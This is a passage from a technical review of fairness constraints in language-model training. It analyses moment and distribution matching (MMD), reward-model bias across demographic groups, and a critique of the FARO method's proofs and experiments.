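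The first experiment constrained average answer length. Ordinary fine-tuning produced answers of 121.6 tokens on average, with a loss of 0.805. When Dhillon and colleagues required an average between 50 and 100 tokens, the model averaged 81.3 with a loss of 0.804. With ranges only 12.5 tokens wide, the loss was still at most 0.811. A developer could limit the quality gap to between −0.02 and 0.02 in the same way, but not to exactly zero, because the barrier needs a range of allowed values.

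The second experiment set minimums for two reward models, one scoring helpfulness and the other harmlessness. It compared the barrier with learned multipliers at three pairs of minimums:

| Minimum helpfulness | Minimum harmlessness | Loss with learned multipliers | Loss with barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.822 | 0.818 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.822 | 0.814 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.825 | 0.820 |

Both methods met the minimums, but the learned multipliers pushed the rewards further above them than necessary, which slightly increased the loss. Dhillon and colleagues found learned multipliers "extremely sensitive" to the learning rate, which fits the overshooting in the 80/60 example. A multiplier that has grown too large takes time to shrink, and until it does, it keeps pushing the rewards up even though the model already satisfies the constraint.

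The barrier's strength depends on the current average reward, which is noisy in a single batch, so Dhillon and colleagues kept a running average over recent batches. They still computed the gradient from fresh answers. The running average lags slightly because the model changes during training, but this is reasonable given how much it reduces the noise. The same method would also suit quality gaps.

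### An adaptive penalty in a speech model

In *ERM-MinMaxGAP*, Pang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a large model with a constraint that compares protected groups directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio, a seven-billion-parameter model that takes speech as input, to name the emotion in English, German and Japanese recordings. For each language they measured the difference in average loss between male and female speakers, and penalised the square of the largest of the three differences.

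After each evaluation on separate data during training, the weight λ on this penalty changes by 0.5 × (gap − 0.02), staying between 0 and 10. This rule resembles a multiplier update with a tolerance of 0.02, but λ multiplies the squared gap, so the penalty's gradient with respect to the gap is 2λ times the gap and shrinks as the gap closes. When the gap is 0.02, the gradient is at most 0.4.

Pang and colleagues compared this rule with fixed weights. F1 is a classification score where higher is better, and the gender gap is the average of four differences in performance, in percentage points.

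| Weight | F1, speech only | Gender gap, speech only | F1, with transcript | Gender gap, with transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.50 | 4.97 | 56.13 | 3.42 |
| 1 | 32.71 | 3.74 | 47.61 | 2.94 |
| 5 | 30.97 | 2.76 | 35.50 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 29.67 | 2.47 | 30.87 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive | 51.38 | 4.34 | 57.68 | 3.53 |

Fixed weights narrowed the gap but made the model much worse at its task. With speech alone, a weight of 10 halved the gap and lowered F1 by 18 points. The adaptive weight raised F1 in both settings, but it closed only about an eighth of the gap with speech alone and slightly widened it when the model also received a transcript. The adaptive weight started at zero, which presumably let the model learn the task first, but it may never have grown large enough to narrow the gap much.

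Pang and colleagues report a single random seed, so some of these differences may be chance. Their speech-only results for the adaptive weight also match those for a penalty on the unsquared gap to two decimals on all seven measures. Two different objectives would hardly ever produce such a match, so one set of figures may be a copying error. The study's clearest finding is therefore that the fixed weights did damage, both with and without transcripts.

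## Constraints on higher moments and whole distributions

Two groups satisfy a first-moment constraint whenever their average quality matches, even if their answers are very different. In the earlier example, with marks out of ten rescaled to run from 0 to 1, every answer to group A scores 0.7, while half of the answers to group B score 0.4 and half score 1.0. We can add a group C, for which one answer in five scores 0.1 and the rest score 0.85.

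| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average squared score | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Average cubed score | 0.343 | 0.532 | 0.492 |
| Share of answers below 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Average of the worst fifth | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The average squared score distinguishes group A from groups B and C, but it does not distinguish B from C, which both have a variance of 0.09. Yet people in group C get a nearly useless answer one time in five, while people in group B never do.

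Matching two moments still limits how many answers can be very poor. With an average of 0.7 and a variance of 0.09, at most 20% of answers can score 0.1 or less, so C is the worst possible case. Fixing only the average would allow up to a third.

In *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, a survey of what learning algorithms optimise, Holland and Tanabe (2021) stress that the average is only one property of a distribution. They list the median, variance and skewness among the alternatives.

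### Equal moments up to order m

A higher-moment constraint requires

E[Q(x, y)^k | a] = E[Q(x, y)^k] for every group a and every k from 1 to m.

With m = 1, this is the first-moment constraint. Each extra moment adds one equation for every group but one, so constraining four moments across 48 groups takes 4 × 47 = 188 equations.

Like expected quality, each of these averages is linear in the answers' probabilities. Variance is not linear, because it subtracts the square of the average. For example, two generators whose answers always score 0.4 and 1.0 respectively each have zero variance, but choosing between them with a fair coin toss for each prompt gives a variance of 0.09.

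If the constraints hold exactly, using average squares is equivalent to using variances, because groups with equal averages and equal average squares also have equal variances. The choice matters when the constraints allow a tolerance. For example, if A averages 0.72 and B averages 0.68, their average squares match only if B's variance is 0.056 larger than A's. A developer who tolerates a small gap in averages but requires equal squares would train the model to give the worse-off group output whose quality varies more.

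### What each moment adds to the tilt

The closest model that satisfies the constraints is still an exponential tilt, with one multiplier for each moment:

p(y) = p₀(y) exp(λ₁Q(y) + λ₂Q(y)² + … + λₘQ(y)^m) / Z.

With only λ₁, the tilt can favour high scores or low ones. Adding λ₂ lets it favour scores in the middle or scores at both ends. When the groups only have to match each other, the multipliers for each power, weighted by the groups' shares of the prompts, sum to zero across groups.

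For example, suppose answers can score 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0, and two equally large groups both average 0.7. Requiring equal average squares as well changes their scores as follows:

| | Score 0.4 | Score 0.7 | Score 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A before | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Group B before | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| Both groups after | 30% | 40% | 30% |

Group B gets fewer poor answers, but group A gets three times as many as before. As with equal averages, the closest model meets the constraint partly by making group A's answers worse.

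The multipliers for group B are λ₁ = 27.9 and λ₂ = −19.9, and those for A have the opposite signs. Within each group, the two multipliers are large and their terms nearly cancel because Q and Q² rise together over this range, so a small error in one multiplier can have a large effect. Replacing Q² with (Q − 0.7)² gives an equivalent pair of constraints, with multipliers for B of 0 on Q and −19.9 on the squared term. The 0.7 has to be fixed, because subtracting each group's current average instead would turn the constraint back into one on variance.

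### How many moments are enough

The mean determines the whole distribution of a yes-or-no score, but for a score with five possible values, the first four moments are needed. Requiring these four moments to be equal across groups for marks from one to five is therefore the same as requiring each mark to be equally common in every group.

Even with a yes-or-no score, a group's average can hide uneven service across prompts. Group B's 60% average in the earlier example could come from prompts that all had a 60% chance of success, or from an even mix of prompts with chances of 90% and 30%. A developer can distinguish these cases by sampling two answers to each prompt. Both answers are acceptable 36% of the time in the first case and 45% in the second. The rate at which both are acceptable depends on products of the generator's probabilities, so it is not linear in them.

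If a score lies between 0 and 1, its infinite sequence of moments determines its distribution. This isn't guaranteed for unbounded scores, since some distributions, such as the lognormal, share all their moments with others. This matters for reward models, whose scores usually have no fixed upper or lower limit.

A few moments determine some distributions more fully than others. The first three are enough to identify group B's. The quantity (Q − 0.4)²(1 − Q) is never negative for scores between 0 and 1, and it is zero for all of B's answers. Its average depends only on the first three moments, so the average is also zero for any group that shares them. Because the quantity is never negative, all of that group's answers must then score 0.4 or 1.0.

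Moments determine a distribution much less closely when its scores are evenly spread. If one group's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second group can have the same first two moments even though a quarter of its answers score exactly 0. If the first four moments match, up to a ninth of the answers can score 0, and if the first ten match, up to one in 36 can.

*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) fine-tunes language models so that the average features of their text match those of real text. It notes that this makes the two distributions equal if the set of features is rich enough. A few powers of a single score are not enough to guarantee this.

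### Noise, feasibility and scale

Kim and Zubizarreta (2023), in *Fair and Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Policy Learning*, estimate how much a treatment helps different people and require the average estimate to be similar across groups. They note that the constraint could be extended to match the first p moments, but this would require stronger mathematical conditions and solving a non-convex, non-linear optimisation problem. They leave this extension for future work.

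A generator avoids part of that difficulty because its raw moments are all linear in its answer probabilities. Kim and Zubizarreta would be constraining powers of a prediction, which are not linear in the prediction's coefficients.

Noise is a more serious problem. Groups B and C differ by 0.04 in their third moment, but with 64 answers per group the standard error of that difference is 0.066. Reducing the standard error to half the difference would take about 680 answers per group. With 64 answers per group, using (Q − 0.7)³ instead of Q³ cuts the standard error to about 0.011. The difference stays the same because the two groups' first two moments match.

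Each extra equation can also mean that reweighting the original model's answers is no longer enough to meet the constraints. If the original model gives group B only answers that score 0.4 or 1.0, their scores average 0.7 only with an even split, which makes the average squared score 0.58. To match group A's 0.49, the model would have to learn to give group B answers that score 0.7.

The effect of giving every moment the same penalty weight or tolerance can also depend heavily on the score's units. Multiplying every score by 10 turns a gap of 0.1 in the average into 1, but a gap of 0.1 in the third moment into 100. If the first m moments match exactly, they still match after a change of units or a constant shift, but not necessarily after a nonlinear transformation. For instance, A and B would have failed even the first-moment constraint if the judges had reported the square of each score.

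### Limiting bad answers directly

If the developer's main worry is bad answers, a simpler approach is to limit how common they are:

P(Q(x, y) < t | a) ≤ δ for every group a.

The threshold t defines a bad answer, and δ is the largest share of bad answers the developer allows. The constraint limits the average of a score that is 1 for a bad answer and 0 otherwise, so the estimators and multipliers from earlier sections still apply. It also works with small samples. With 64 answers per group and a threshold of 0.3, the shares of bad answers for B and C differ by 20 percentage points, with a standard error of five points.

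The limit is one-sided, so no group has to get worse answers to meet it. Cutting group C's share of bad answers from 20% to 5% by tilting raises its average score from 0.70 to 0.81. Earlier work on fair regression instead required equality at a few chosen thresholds, which, like other equality constraints, can harm the better-served group.

A limit of this kind ignores everything except the threshold. Group B passes with half of its answers at 0.4, and group C would pass if all its bad answers improved from 0.1 to 0.31. A floor on the average score of the worst fifth of answers is more sensitive to how bad they are. This average is known in finance as conditional value-at-risk, and Holland and Tanabe describe it as central to the design of financial risk measures. For the worst share α, it equals the largest value over all c of

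c − E[max(c − Q, 0) | a] / α.

For a fixed c, this expression is linear in the answer probabilities, so training can treat c as one more parameter, as it can when it compares every group with a common number.

Rare failures remain hard to measure with either method. If 1% of answers are bad, about half of all batches of 64 answers contain no bad ones. Estimating that rate with a standard error of a quarter of a percentage point requires about 1,600 answers per group.

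### Matching whole distributions with a kernel

A developer who doesn't want to choose thresholds or moments can compare whole distributions. *Fairness Through Matching* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2025) calls equality of the whole distribution of predictions "strong" demographic parity and lists several distances for measuring departures from it. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average change in scores that would turn one group's distribution into the other's, and it is 0.27 between B and C. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest difference, over all thresholds, in the share of scores at or below the threshold, and it is 0.5 for the same two groups. Total variation is less useful for finely graded scores because it takes its maximum value of 1 whenever two groups have no scores in common, even if one always scores 0.70 and the other 0.71.

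Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is easier to use in training. It relies on a kernel, which is a formula for how similar two scores are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(s, t) = exp(−(s − t)²/l²).

The similarity is 1 for equal scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the kernel length l. The squared discrepancy between groups A and B is

MMD² = E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(t, t′)] − 2E[k(s, t)],

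where s and s′ are the scores of two independent answers to group A, and t and t′ those of two answers to group B. It adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. With l = 0.3, it is 0.77 between A and B and 0.41 between B and C, even though B and C have the same first two moments.

Expanding the square in the kernel's exponent produces a factor exp(2st/l²), whose series contains every power of s and t. MMD therefore combines differences in all moments into one number, which is zero only if the distributions are identical. It is also convex in the answer probabilities, which makes it easier to minimise than a difference in variances.

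The kernel length l determines which differences most affect the squared MMD. A long kernel gives most weight to the lowest moments. Since A and B have equal averages, their squared MMD falls to 0.02 with l = 1 and to 0.000002 with l = 10. A short kernel treats almost any two different scores as completely dissimilar. With l = 0.1, if one group always scores 0.7 and the other always scores 0.9, their squared MMD is 1.96, close to the maximum of 2, so a small improvement in the worse-served group would barely lower the penalty.

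The MinDiff training framework adds such a discrepancy to the usual loss with a fixed weight. Prost, Qian and colleagues introduced it in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching* (2019). With more than two groups, a developer can match each group to the overall distribution, as *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) does. For overlapping groups, the paper replaces the overall distribution with a weighted mixture of the groups' distributions.

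### Experiments on classifiers

Prost and colleagues trained a small neural network on census records of over 40,000 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They wanted men and women who earned less than that to be wrongly classified as high earners equally often. Without a fairness penalty, the network was 84.5% accurate and the error rates for men and women differed by 0.12.

They compared MMD with an older penalty on the correlation between predictions and sex, averaging twenty runs at each of several weights. The correlation penalty never brought the difference below 0.02, and at high weights accuracy fell to about 65%. MMD brought the difference below 0.01 with accuracy above 83%. The best kernel lengths were between 0.1 and 0.5, close to the standard deviation of the predictions.

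Prost and colleagues suspect that the correlation penalty fell short because it matches only the mean and variance. With two groups, however, zero correlation guarantees only equal means, so their experiment compares matching one moment with matching all of them. It doesn't show how much adding only the second moment would have helped.

MMD also did better than the correlation penalty in two of Google's production systems. In a classifier, the false-positive rate for the protected group was 5.22 times that of the majority with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD. In a recommender system, the correlation penalty removed 60% of the gap in ranking accuracy between two subgroups, and MMD removed 65% of what was left. Overall performance did not decline in either system.

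A more recent experiment isolates the effect of matching means. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) removed half of the women with high-level occupations from Dutch census data, then predicted which people had such jobs. They penalised differences between women's and men's average scores, separately for people with and without these jobs.

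| Method | Gap in average scores | Gap in error rates | Ranking accuracy (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.041 and 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.896 |
| Equal averages | 0.000 and 0.000 | 0.081 | 0.883 |
| Equal distributions | not reported | 0.024 | 0.881 |

Making the groups' average scores equal increased the gap in error rates, while aligning the whole score distributions more than halved it, with almost the same loss of ranking accuracy. Error rates depend on how many scores fall on the wrong side of a threshold, which can differ widely between two groups with the same average score. Equal average quality could likewise leave one group with far more bad answers, but this experiment tested a classifier's scores, not the quality of text.

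*Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024) applied MMD to a language model, again for classification. Google's PaLM 2 S, now an old model, classified online comments as toxic or non-toxic, with about 405,000 comments for training and 21,600 for testing. When the researchers prompted the model for a yes or no, it flagged harmless comments mentioning Muslims 1.89 times as often as those mentioning Christians, and harmless comments mentioning Jews 1.48 times as often. A separate classifier trained on the model's internal activations had higher ratios, 2.24 and 1.71.

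Asking the model to be fair still left both groups with false-positive rates about 40% above that for comments mentioning Christians. Adding MMD to the activation-based classifier's training loss gave the best balance between accuracy and fairness. For the yes-or-no version, the researchers left the language model unchanged and trained a small second model to adjust its answers. The second model's loss was the KL divergence from the original decisions plus a weighted MMD term, a form close to the constrained objective for a generator. The second model reduced the disparity without a severe loss of accuracy. It also helped when applied without retraining to the larger PaLM 2 L, though accuracy fell more.

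In these experiments, the penalty acts on the probability the model assigns to "toxic", which software can differentiate directly. But the quality of a generated answer is known only after sampling and scoring it, so an MMD penalty on quality would need a gradient estimator like the one for expected quality.

### Generated text

No published experiment has trained a language model to equalise the second or higher moments, or the whole distribution, of output quality across groups. Related experiments have matched other properties of text.

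*Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2019) used the Wasserstein distance to compare how positive or negative a model's texts were when a sensitive attribute in the prompt changed. Two training methods reduced the difference and kept the text about as fluent. Sentiment doesn't measure output quality, though, because a positive text can still be useless.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, showed how to train with MMD on a language model's own samples. They wanted the model to draw outcomes with stated probabilities, such as flips of a biased coin. They used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Giving every answer in the group the same reward for how well the group matches the target would not work, because subtracting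 the average would leave zero for all of them. They therefore reward each answer separately by

2 × (target probability of its outcome − share of the other answers with that outcome).

An outcome that comes up too often thus gets a negative reward. Before GRPO subtracts the average, the expected update exactly follows the gradient of the squared MMD. Subtracting the average adds a small push towards repeating the same outcomes, and this push shrinks as the group of answers grows.

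A small Qwen model originally gave heads a probability of 67.8% for a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. Training reduced this to 4.1%, which is still about eight times the target. A similar relative error in the share of bad answers would matter a great deal to users.

The same approach would also apply to quality across groups. The reward for an answer to group A would be its score's average similarity to group B's scores minus its average similarity to A's other scores, with the result doubled. In the running example with l = 0.3, an answer to A that scores 0.7 would get −1.26, and one that scores 0.4 would get +0.28. Kernel matching would encourage poor answers to A, the reliably served group, as requiring equal second moments would.

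*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general method, which uses reinforcement learning to match the distribution of outputs across any set of categories to a target. The paper mentions fairness constraints as one use. A developer could use bands of quality as the categories, but would have to choose a target share for each band in advance.

Demir and colleagues still come closest to testing equal quality. Their stated aim is similar reward distributions across groups, and they match the expected reward as a natural way to pursue it. After training with their second version, which scores both groups' answers under the same prompt, the average rewards still differed by 0.41 to 0.97 points, less than after ordinary reinforcement learning. They report no figures for the spread or tails of the rewards.

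Demir and colleagues also tried matching the text itself, by penalising differences between the next-token probabilities under the two prompts. If these probabilities matched perfectly, the two distributions of answers would be identical, and so would every moment of their quality under a common scoring rule. In practice, the match was imperfect. When the model was asked about the role of a male or female "change management executive", the average divergence between the two versions was only 0.007 per token, yet the model gave the woman extra duties as a gender and inclusion expert. Small differences at each token can add up over a long answer.

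Extending their reward constraint to higher moments would give noisy estimates, because they sample only 16 answers per prompt. With 16 answers per group, the standard error of the third-moment difference between B and C is 0.13, three times the difference. Pooling answers from many prompts would reduce the noise, but a reward model can add a different constant to the scores under each prompt. Even when both sets of answers are scored under the same prompt, this constant cancels out of the difference in average squares only if the average scores already match. A Gaussian kernel avoids this problem because it depends only on differences between scores. A developer could compute MMD separately for each pair of prompts and average the results over many pairs.

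## Unfairness in the reward model that scores the output

A first-moment constraint equalises groups' average scores on a proxy for quality, usually a reward model's score. If the reward model underrates good answers to one group, the groups' answers will differ in true quality even when their average scores are equal.

### How a scoring error becomes a quality gap

Suppose an assistant gives both groups answers with a true average quality of 7 out of 10, but the reward model scores every answer to group B one point too low. The average scores are then 7 for A and 6 for B. With equally large groups and equally varied scores, the closest model that satisfies the constraint has an average score of 6.5 for both. The true averages are now 6.5 for A and 7.5 for B, so training has created a one-point gap in true quality.

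The opposite error can hide a real gap. If B's answers are truly worth 6 but the reward model scores them one point too high, both groups' scores average 7 and the constraint changes nothing.

More generally, let b(a) be the reward model's average error on group a. Equal average scores mean that q(A) + b(A) = q(B) + b(B), so

q(A) − q(B) = b(B) − b(A).

A reward model error that is the same for both groups cancels out. Any difference between the groups' errors becomes a difference in true quality of the same size, and sampling more answers does not reduce it.

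A constant error of this kind does not affect ordinary reward training. Adding one point to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the exponential tilt unchanged, because Z grows by the same factor as the exponentiated rewards. The generator becomes sensitive to the error only when the equality constraint is added.

Training can also change the error in a group's measured quality. Suppose the reward model in the 80/60 example scores every answer to A correctly but scores a random tenth of the answers to B wrongly. B's measured quality is then 58% instead of 60%. In the closest model with equal scores, both groups have a measured quality of 70.2%, but B's true quality is 69.6%. The reward model underrated B's answers before training and slightly overrates them afterwards, because training raises the probability of the answers to B that it scores as good, including those it scores wrongly.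 A correction measured before training can therefore have the wrong sign afterwards.

### Identical answers with different scores

Demir and colleagues measured this kind of error directly. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in their invariant pairs, where race or gender should make no difference, and kept the answers that needed no rewording between the two versions. They then scored each answer under both prompts with Skywork, a widely used reward model. The same answer scored about 0.24 points higher when the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a black one, or a man instead of a woman.

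An answer that scores 0.24 higher than another answer to the same prompt has a 56% chance of being preferred, so the error is modest. But a constraint on these raw rewards would still require answers for black people and women to be 0.24 points better than those for white people and men.

Each answer also received a smaller bonus under the prompt it was written for, about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. The constant difference of 0.24 does not affect ordinary reinforcement learning, but the bonus rewards the generator for tailoring its answers to the group.

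Other reward models have the opposite bias. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on legal advice from Reddit and used it to score two copies of the same answer, one starting with "I am a woman" and the other with "I am a man". It scored the woman's copy higher about 90% of the time. It also scored "I am black" higher than "I am white" about 79% of the time. Answers rarely start like this, and these percentages don't measure how large the score differences were. Still, developers can't assume that the error always disadvantages the same groups, so they have to measure it for each reward model.

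A reward model can also be less accurate for one group. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 items from RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. Rule-based programs translated the prompts and answers into AAVE. All 17 models picked the better answer less often in AAVE, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For a prompt asking for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model preferred the answer that refused when the text was in standard English but the answer that supplied a PIN when it was in AAVE.

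All 17 models also gave lower scores to the AAVE versions of answers. Unnatural text may explain part of this gap, because results were mixed on 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly on Twitter. Six models scored the AAVE versions significantly lower, and nine scored them significantly higher. But those texts had no prompts, so they were unlike what reward models normally score. Mire and colleagues did not run the most useful test for a constraint on users' groups, which would score the same answer under both versions of a question.

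### Eight reward models and 16,000 abstracts

These tests keep the content of the prompt or answer the same. Song and colleagues instead tested whether reward models give equal average scores to groups that write about different things. They collected 2,000 abstracts in each of eight disciplines, including physics, economics and computer science. Eight reward models scored each abstract as a response to a prompt that gave the paper's title and asked for an abstract.

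In every reward model, the disciplines' average scores differed by far more than chance would explain. Of the 28 pairs of disciplines, 23 to 26 differed significantly, depending on the model.

With 16,000 abstracts, even small differences are statistically significant, so significance is a poor guide to their size. Song and colleagues measured size by dividing the largest difference between two disciplines by the model's average reward. The table compares this normalised gap with the share of the variation in scores that lies between disciplines, calculated from the paper's test statistics.

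| Reward model | RewardBench rank | Normalised gap | Share of variation between disciplines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1 | 12.5% | 16% |
| ArmoRM | 2 | 9.8% | 3% |
| GRM | 8 | 82.1% | 6% |
| FsfairX | 12 | −111.5% | 9% |
| Eurus | 16 | 39.5% | 6% |
| Tulu 2.5 | 19 | 262.9% | 14% |
| RM-Mistral | 22 | 110.6% | 11% |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 23 | 87.5% | 18% |

The normalised gap is unreliable because a reward has no natural zero. If two disciplines have average rewards of 1 and 2, the gap is 67% of the mean. Adding 10 to every reward leaves all preferences unchanged but shrinks the normalised gap to 9%. The normalised gap can be very large if the average reward is close to zero, and it is negative if the average is negative, as with FsfairX.

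Song and colleagues conclude that the best reward models are also the fairest, since the top two have the smallest normalised gaps. The last column only partly supports this. Nemotron, the top-ranked model, has the second-largest share of variation between disciplines, although the other seven models follow the expected order fairly closely.

The benchmark assumes that abstracts from different disciplines have equal true quality, which may be false even though experts wrote them all. The abstracts may also differ in length or style, and a reward model that gives long answers higher scores would then favour some disciplines without any bias towards the subject. The benchmark uses disciplines in place of social groups, so its results don't measure unfairness to women or speakers of AAVE. They show that average rewards can differ considerably between sets of prompts on different topics. A constraint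 that compares groups over their own prompts would treat such differences as differences in quality.

### Training the reward model under a fairness constraint

One response is to correct the reward model before it trains the generator. Choi and colleagues propose a method for this called Fairness Aware Reward Optimization (FARO). It starts from pairs of responses in which a person has chosen one. For each pair, the reward model's scores imply a probability p that the person would make that choice:

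p = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])),

where y₁ is the chosen response and y₂ the rejected one. FARO trains the reward model on its usual loss while requiring the average of p to be nearly the same in every group, with one group as the reference:

|E[p | group 1] − E[p | group i]| ≤ γᵢ for every other group i.

This version is demographic parity. A second version compares groups within each level of another attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age. A third, based on equalised odds, compares groups separately among pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and pairs that it ranks wrongly. This third condition depends on the model's own predictions, so training can meet it partly by changing which pairs the model ranks correctly.

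All three versions equalise how reliably the reward model predicts each group's preferences. They do not equalise the expected quality of the answers each group receives, and they do not prevent the error in the opening example. If the reward model scores every answer to group B one point too low, both rewards in the formula fall by one point and p stays the same. A reward model can therefore satisfy FARO exactly and still cause a one-point gap in true quality when its scores are used in a first-moment constraint on the generator.

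### Averaged solutions and averaged weights

FARO uses multipliers to weight constraint violations. In each round, it starts from random parameters, minimises the loss plus the weighted violations, and then raises the multipliers on constraints that the reward model violates. After T rounds, it returns the average of the parameters from all rounds.

Choi and colleagues give a certificate, meaning a proven upper bound on the remaining violation. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

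ρ + Õ(R/√T) + O(√(log(1/δ)/n)).

Here ρ is the error left by the minimisation in each round, R is the largest value a multiplier may take, and n is the number of examples from the smallest group. O leaves out constant factors, and Õ also leaves out slowly growing ones. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the second term, and quadrupling the data from the smallest group halves the third.

However, the proof has a gap. It bounds the average violation over all rounds, then uses convexity to apply that bound to the averaged parameters. This step is valid if each violation is a convex function of the parameters. But the constraint limits the difference between two groups in both directions, so the difference and its negative must both be convex, which is true only if the difference is linear in the parameters. It isn't linear here, because p is an S-shaped function of the rewards, which come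 from a neural network.

Averaging the weights of two networks can produce one that doesn't work, even when both compute the same function. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Weights of 2 and 2 multiply the input by 4, and so do weights of −2 and −2, but averaging the two pairs gives 0 and 0, so the averaged network always outputs zero. A reward model that scores every answer zero would satisfy the parity constraint, since p would always be 50%, but it would be useless.

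Reordering the units in a layer doesn't change what a network computes, so larger networks have many more equivalent arrangements. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024) explains that a straight line between a network and a reordered copy tends to pass through parameters with a much higher loss. Previous evidence showed only that suitable reordering can connect networks in pairs, but averaging many rounds requires all of them to be connected at once.

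Using wider networks may help. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that merged networks improve as they get wider and eventually match the originals without reordering neurons. Reward models that start from the same pretrained language model may also stay close enough to average well. But neither width nor a shared starting point guarantees that the averaged network satisfies the fairness constraint.

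FARO's optimiser comes from *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018), whose theory avoids the problem because its guarantee covers a model drawn at random from the rounds. Cotter et al. note that replacing the draw with an average requires convexity. They also prove that the draw needs at most one more model than there are constraints. Two groups need two constraints, one in each direction, so they would require at most three models.

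Averaging the models' predicted probabilities would also preserve the guarantee, because the parity constraint is linear in p. But reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, and averaged probabilities generally do not correspond to any single set of scores.

### From a fair reward model to a fair generator

Choi and colleagues also state a transfer theorem for two generators that start from the same model and train with the same KL penalty. The generator trained with the FARO reward should have a group disparity no larger than that of the one trained with an ordinary reward, apart from the small error in the certificate. In the proof, they assert that a smaller disparity in the reward model always leads to a smaller disparity in the generator.

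This does not hold if disparity means a gap in output quality. In the 80/60 example, suppose people compare acceptable answers with unacceptable ones, making the same number of comparisons for each group. They choose the acceptable answer 73% of the time for group A and 88% for group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward: lead of acceptable answers | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Ordinary reward: average of p | 61% | 79% |
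| Ordinary reward: acceptable answers after training | 92% | 92% |
| Exact parity: lead of acceptable answers | 1.47 | 0.80 |
| Exact parity: average of p | 64% | 64% |
| Exact parity: acceptable answers after training | 95% | 77% |

With β = 1, the ordinary reward happens to close the gap because it favors acceptable answers more strongly in group B, which offsets B's lower starting point. That difference violates FARO's parity constraint, and removing it leaves the generator with a gap of almost 18 points.

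The theorem holds for a narrower kind of disparity. After ideal training, β times the change in an answer's log-probability equals its reward plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. If disparity means the difference between groups in how well these changes predict their preferences, the reward model's parity carries over exactly to the generator, though users would have no reason to notice it.

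A second result shows that fine-tuning can widen an existing gap by at most √(2 × KL). The KL divergence must be measured on each group's own prompts. Suppose group B sends 10% of the prompts and its share of acceptable answers falls from 60% to 10%, while group A's stays at 80%. The divergence averaged over all prompts is 0.055, which would limit the gap's growth to 33 points, but the gap grows by 50 points.

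### What the FARO experiments measured

The clearest result comes from ACSEmployment, a US census dataset for predicting who has a job. An ordinary classifier had a parity gap of 0.037, and adjusting its decisions after training reduced the gap to 0.026. Training with FARO's parity constraint reduced it to 0.007. FARO's accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 87.7% for the ordinary classifier, a difference within the margins of error. The parity constraint hardly changed the gap in equalised odds, another measure of fairness, which was 0.111 compared with 0.112 for the ordinary classifier. This task involves no text or human preferences, so it tests the constraint and the optimiser but not fair text generation.

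For language models, Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a dataset of human preferences that includes participants' demographic information. They first used the reward models to choose answers on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes. On questions that didn't give enough information to answer, the parity version lowered the bias score from 14.7 to 6.8 for Gemma 2 2B, from 11.9 to 9.2 for Phi-3 Mini and from 11.4 to 9.1 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose.

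The comparison was with the original language models, not with reward models trained on PRISM without a fairness constraint. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the preference data or from using a reward model at all.

In another test, each language model wrote ten responses to prompts mentioning various identities, and the reward model picked one. For Gemma, the best FARO version cut average toxicity to 19% of its level in responses sampled directly. For the other two models, the best versions cut it only to 91% and 93%.

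These tests scored fixed options or chose among finished responses, so they did not show whether reinforcement learning transfers fairness to a generator. Another experiment varied β for Gemma but again measured performance on BBQ. None of the experiments compared the quality of the answers different groups of users received.

### Constraining the scorer or the generator

Correcting the reward model makes sense when its scores for one group's answers are unreliable, for example because the preference data contains few of that group's comparisons. But even a perfectly accurate reward model can leave the generator's output quality unequal. In the earlier calculation, ordinary reward training moved the assistant from 80% and 60% to 92% and 80%. A constraint on the generator can close that gap, but only in the reward model's scores.

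Demir and colleagues tested both approaches on the same four-billion-parameter model. To correct the scorer, they made a second version of each prompt by swapping words such as "she" and "he", then replaced each answer's reward with the average of its rewards under the two versions. This gives identical answers identical scores, but it doesn't penalise disagreement between the two rewards, so an answer with rewards of 10 and 2 still beats one with rewards of 5 and 5. To constrain the generator, they matched the average rewards of the two groups' answers under the same prompt.

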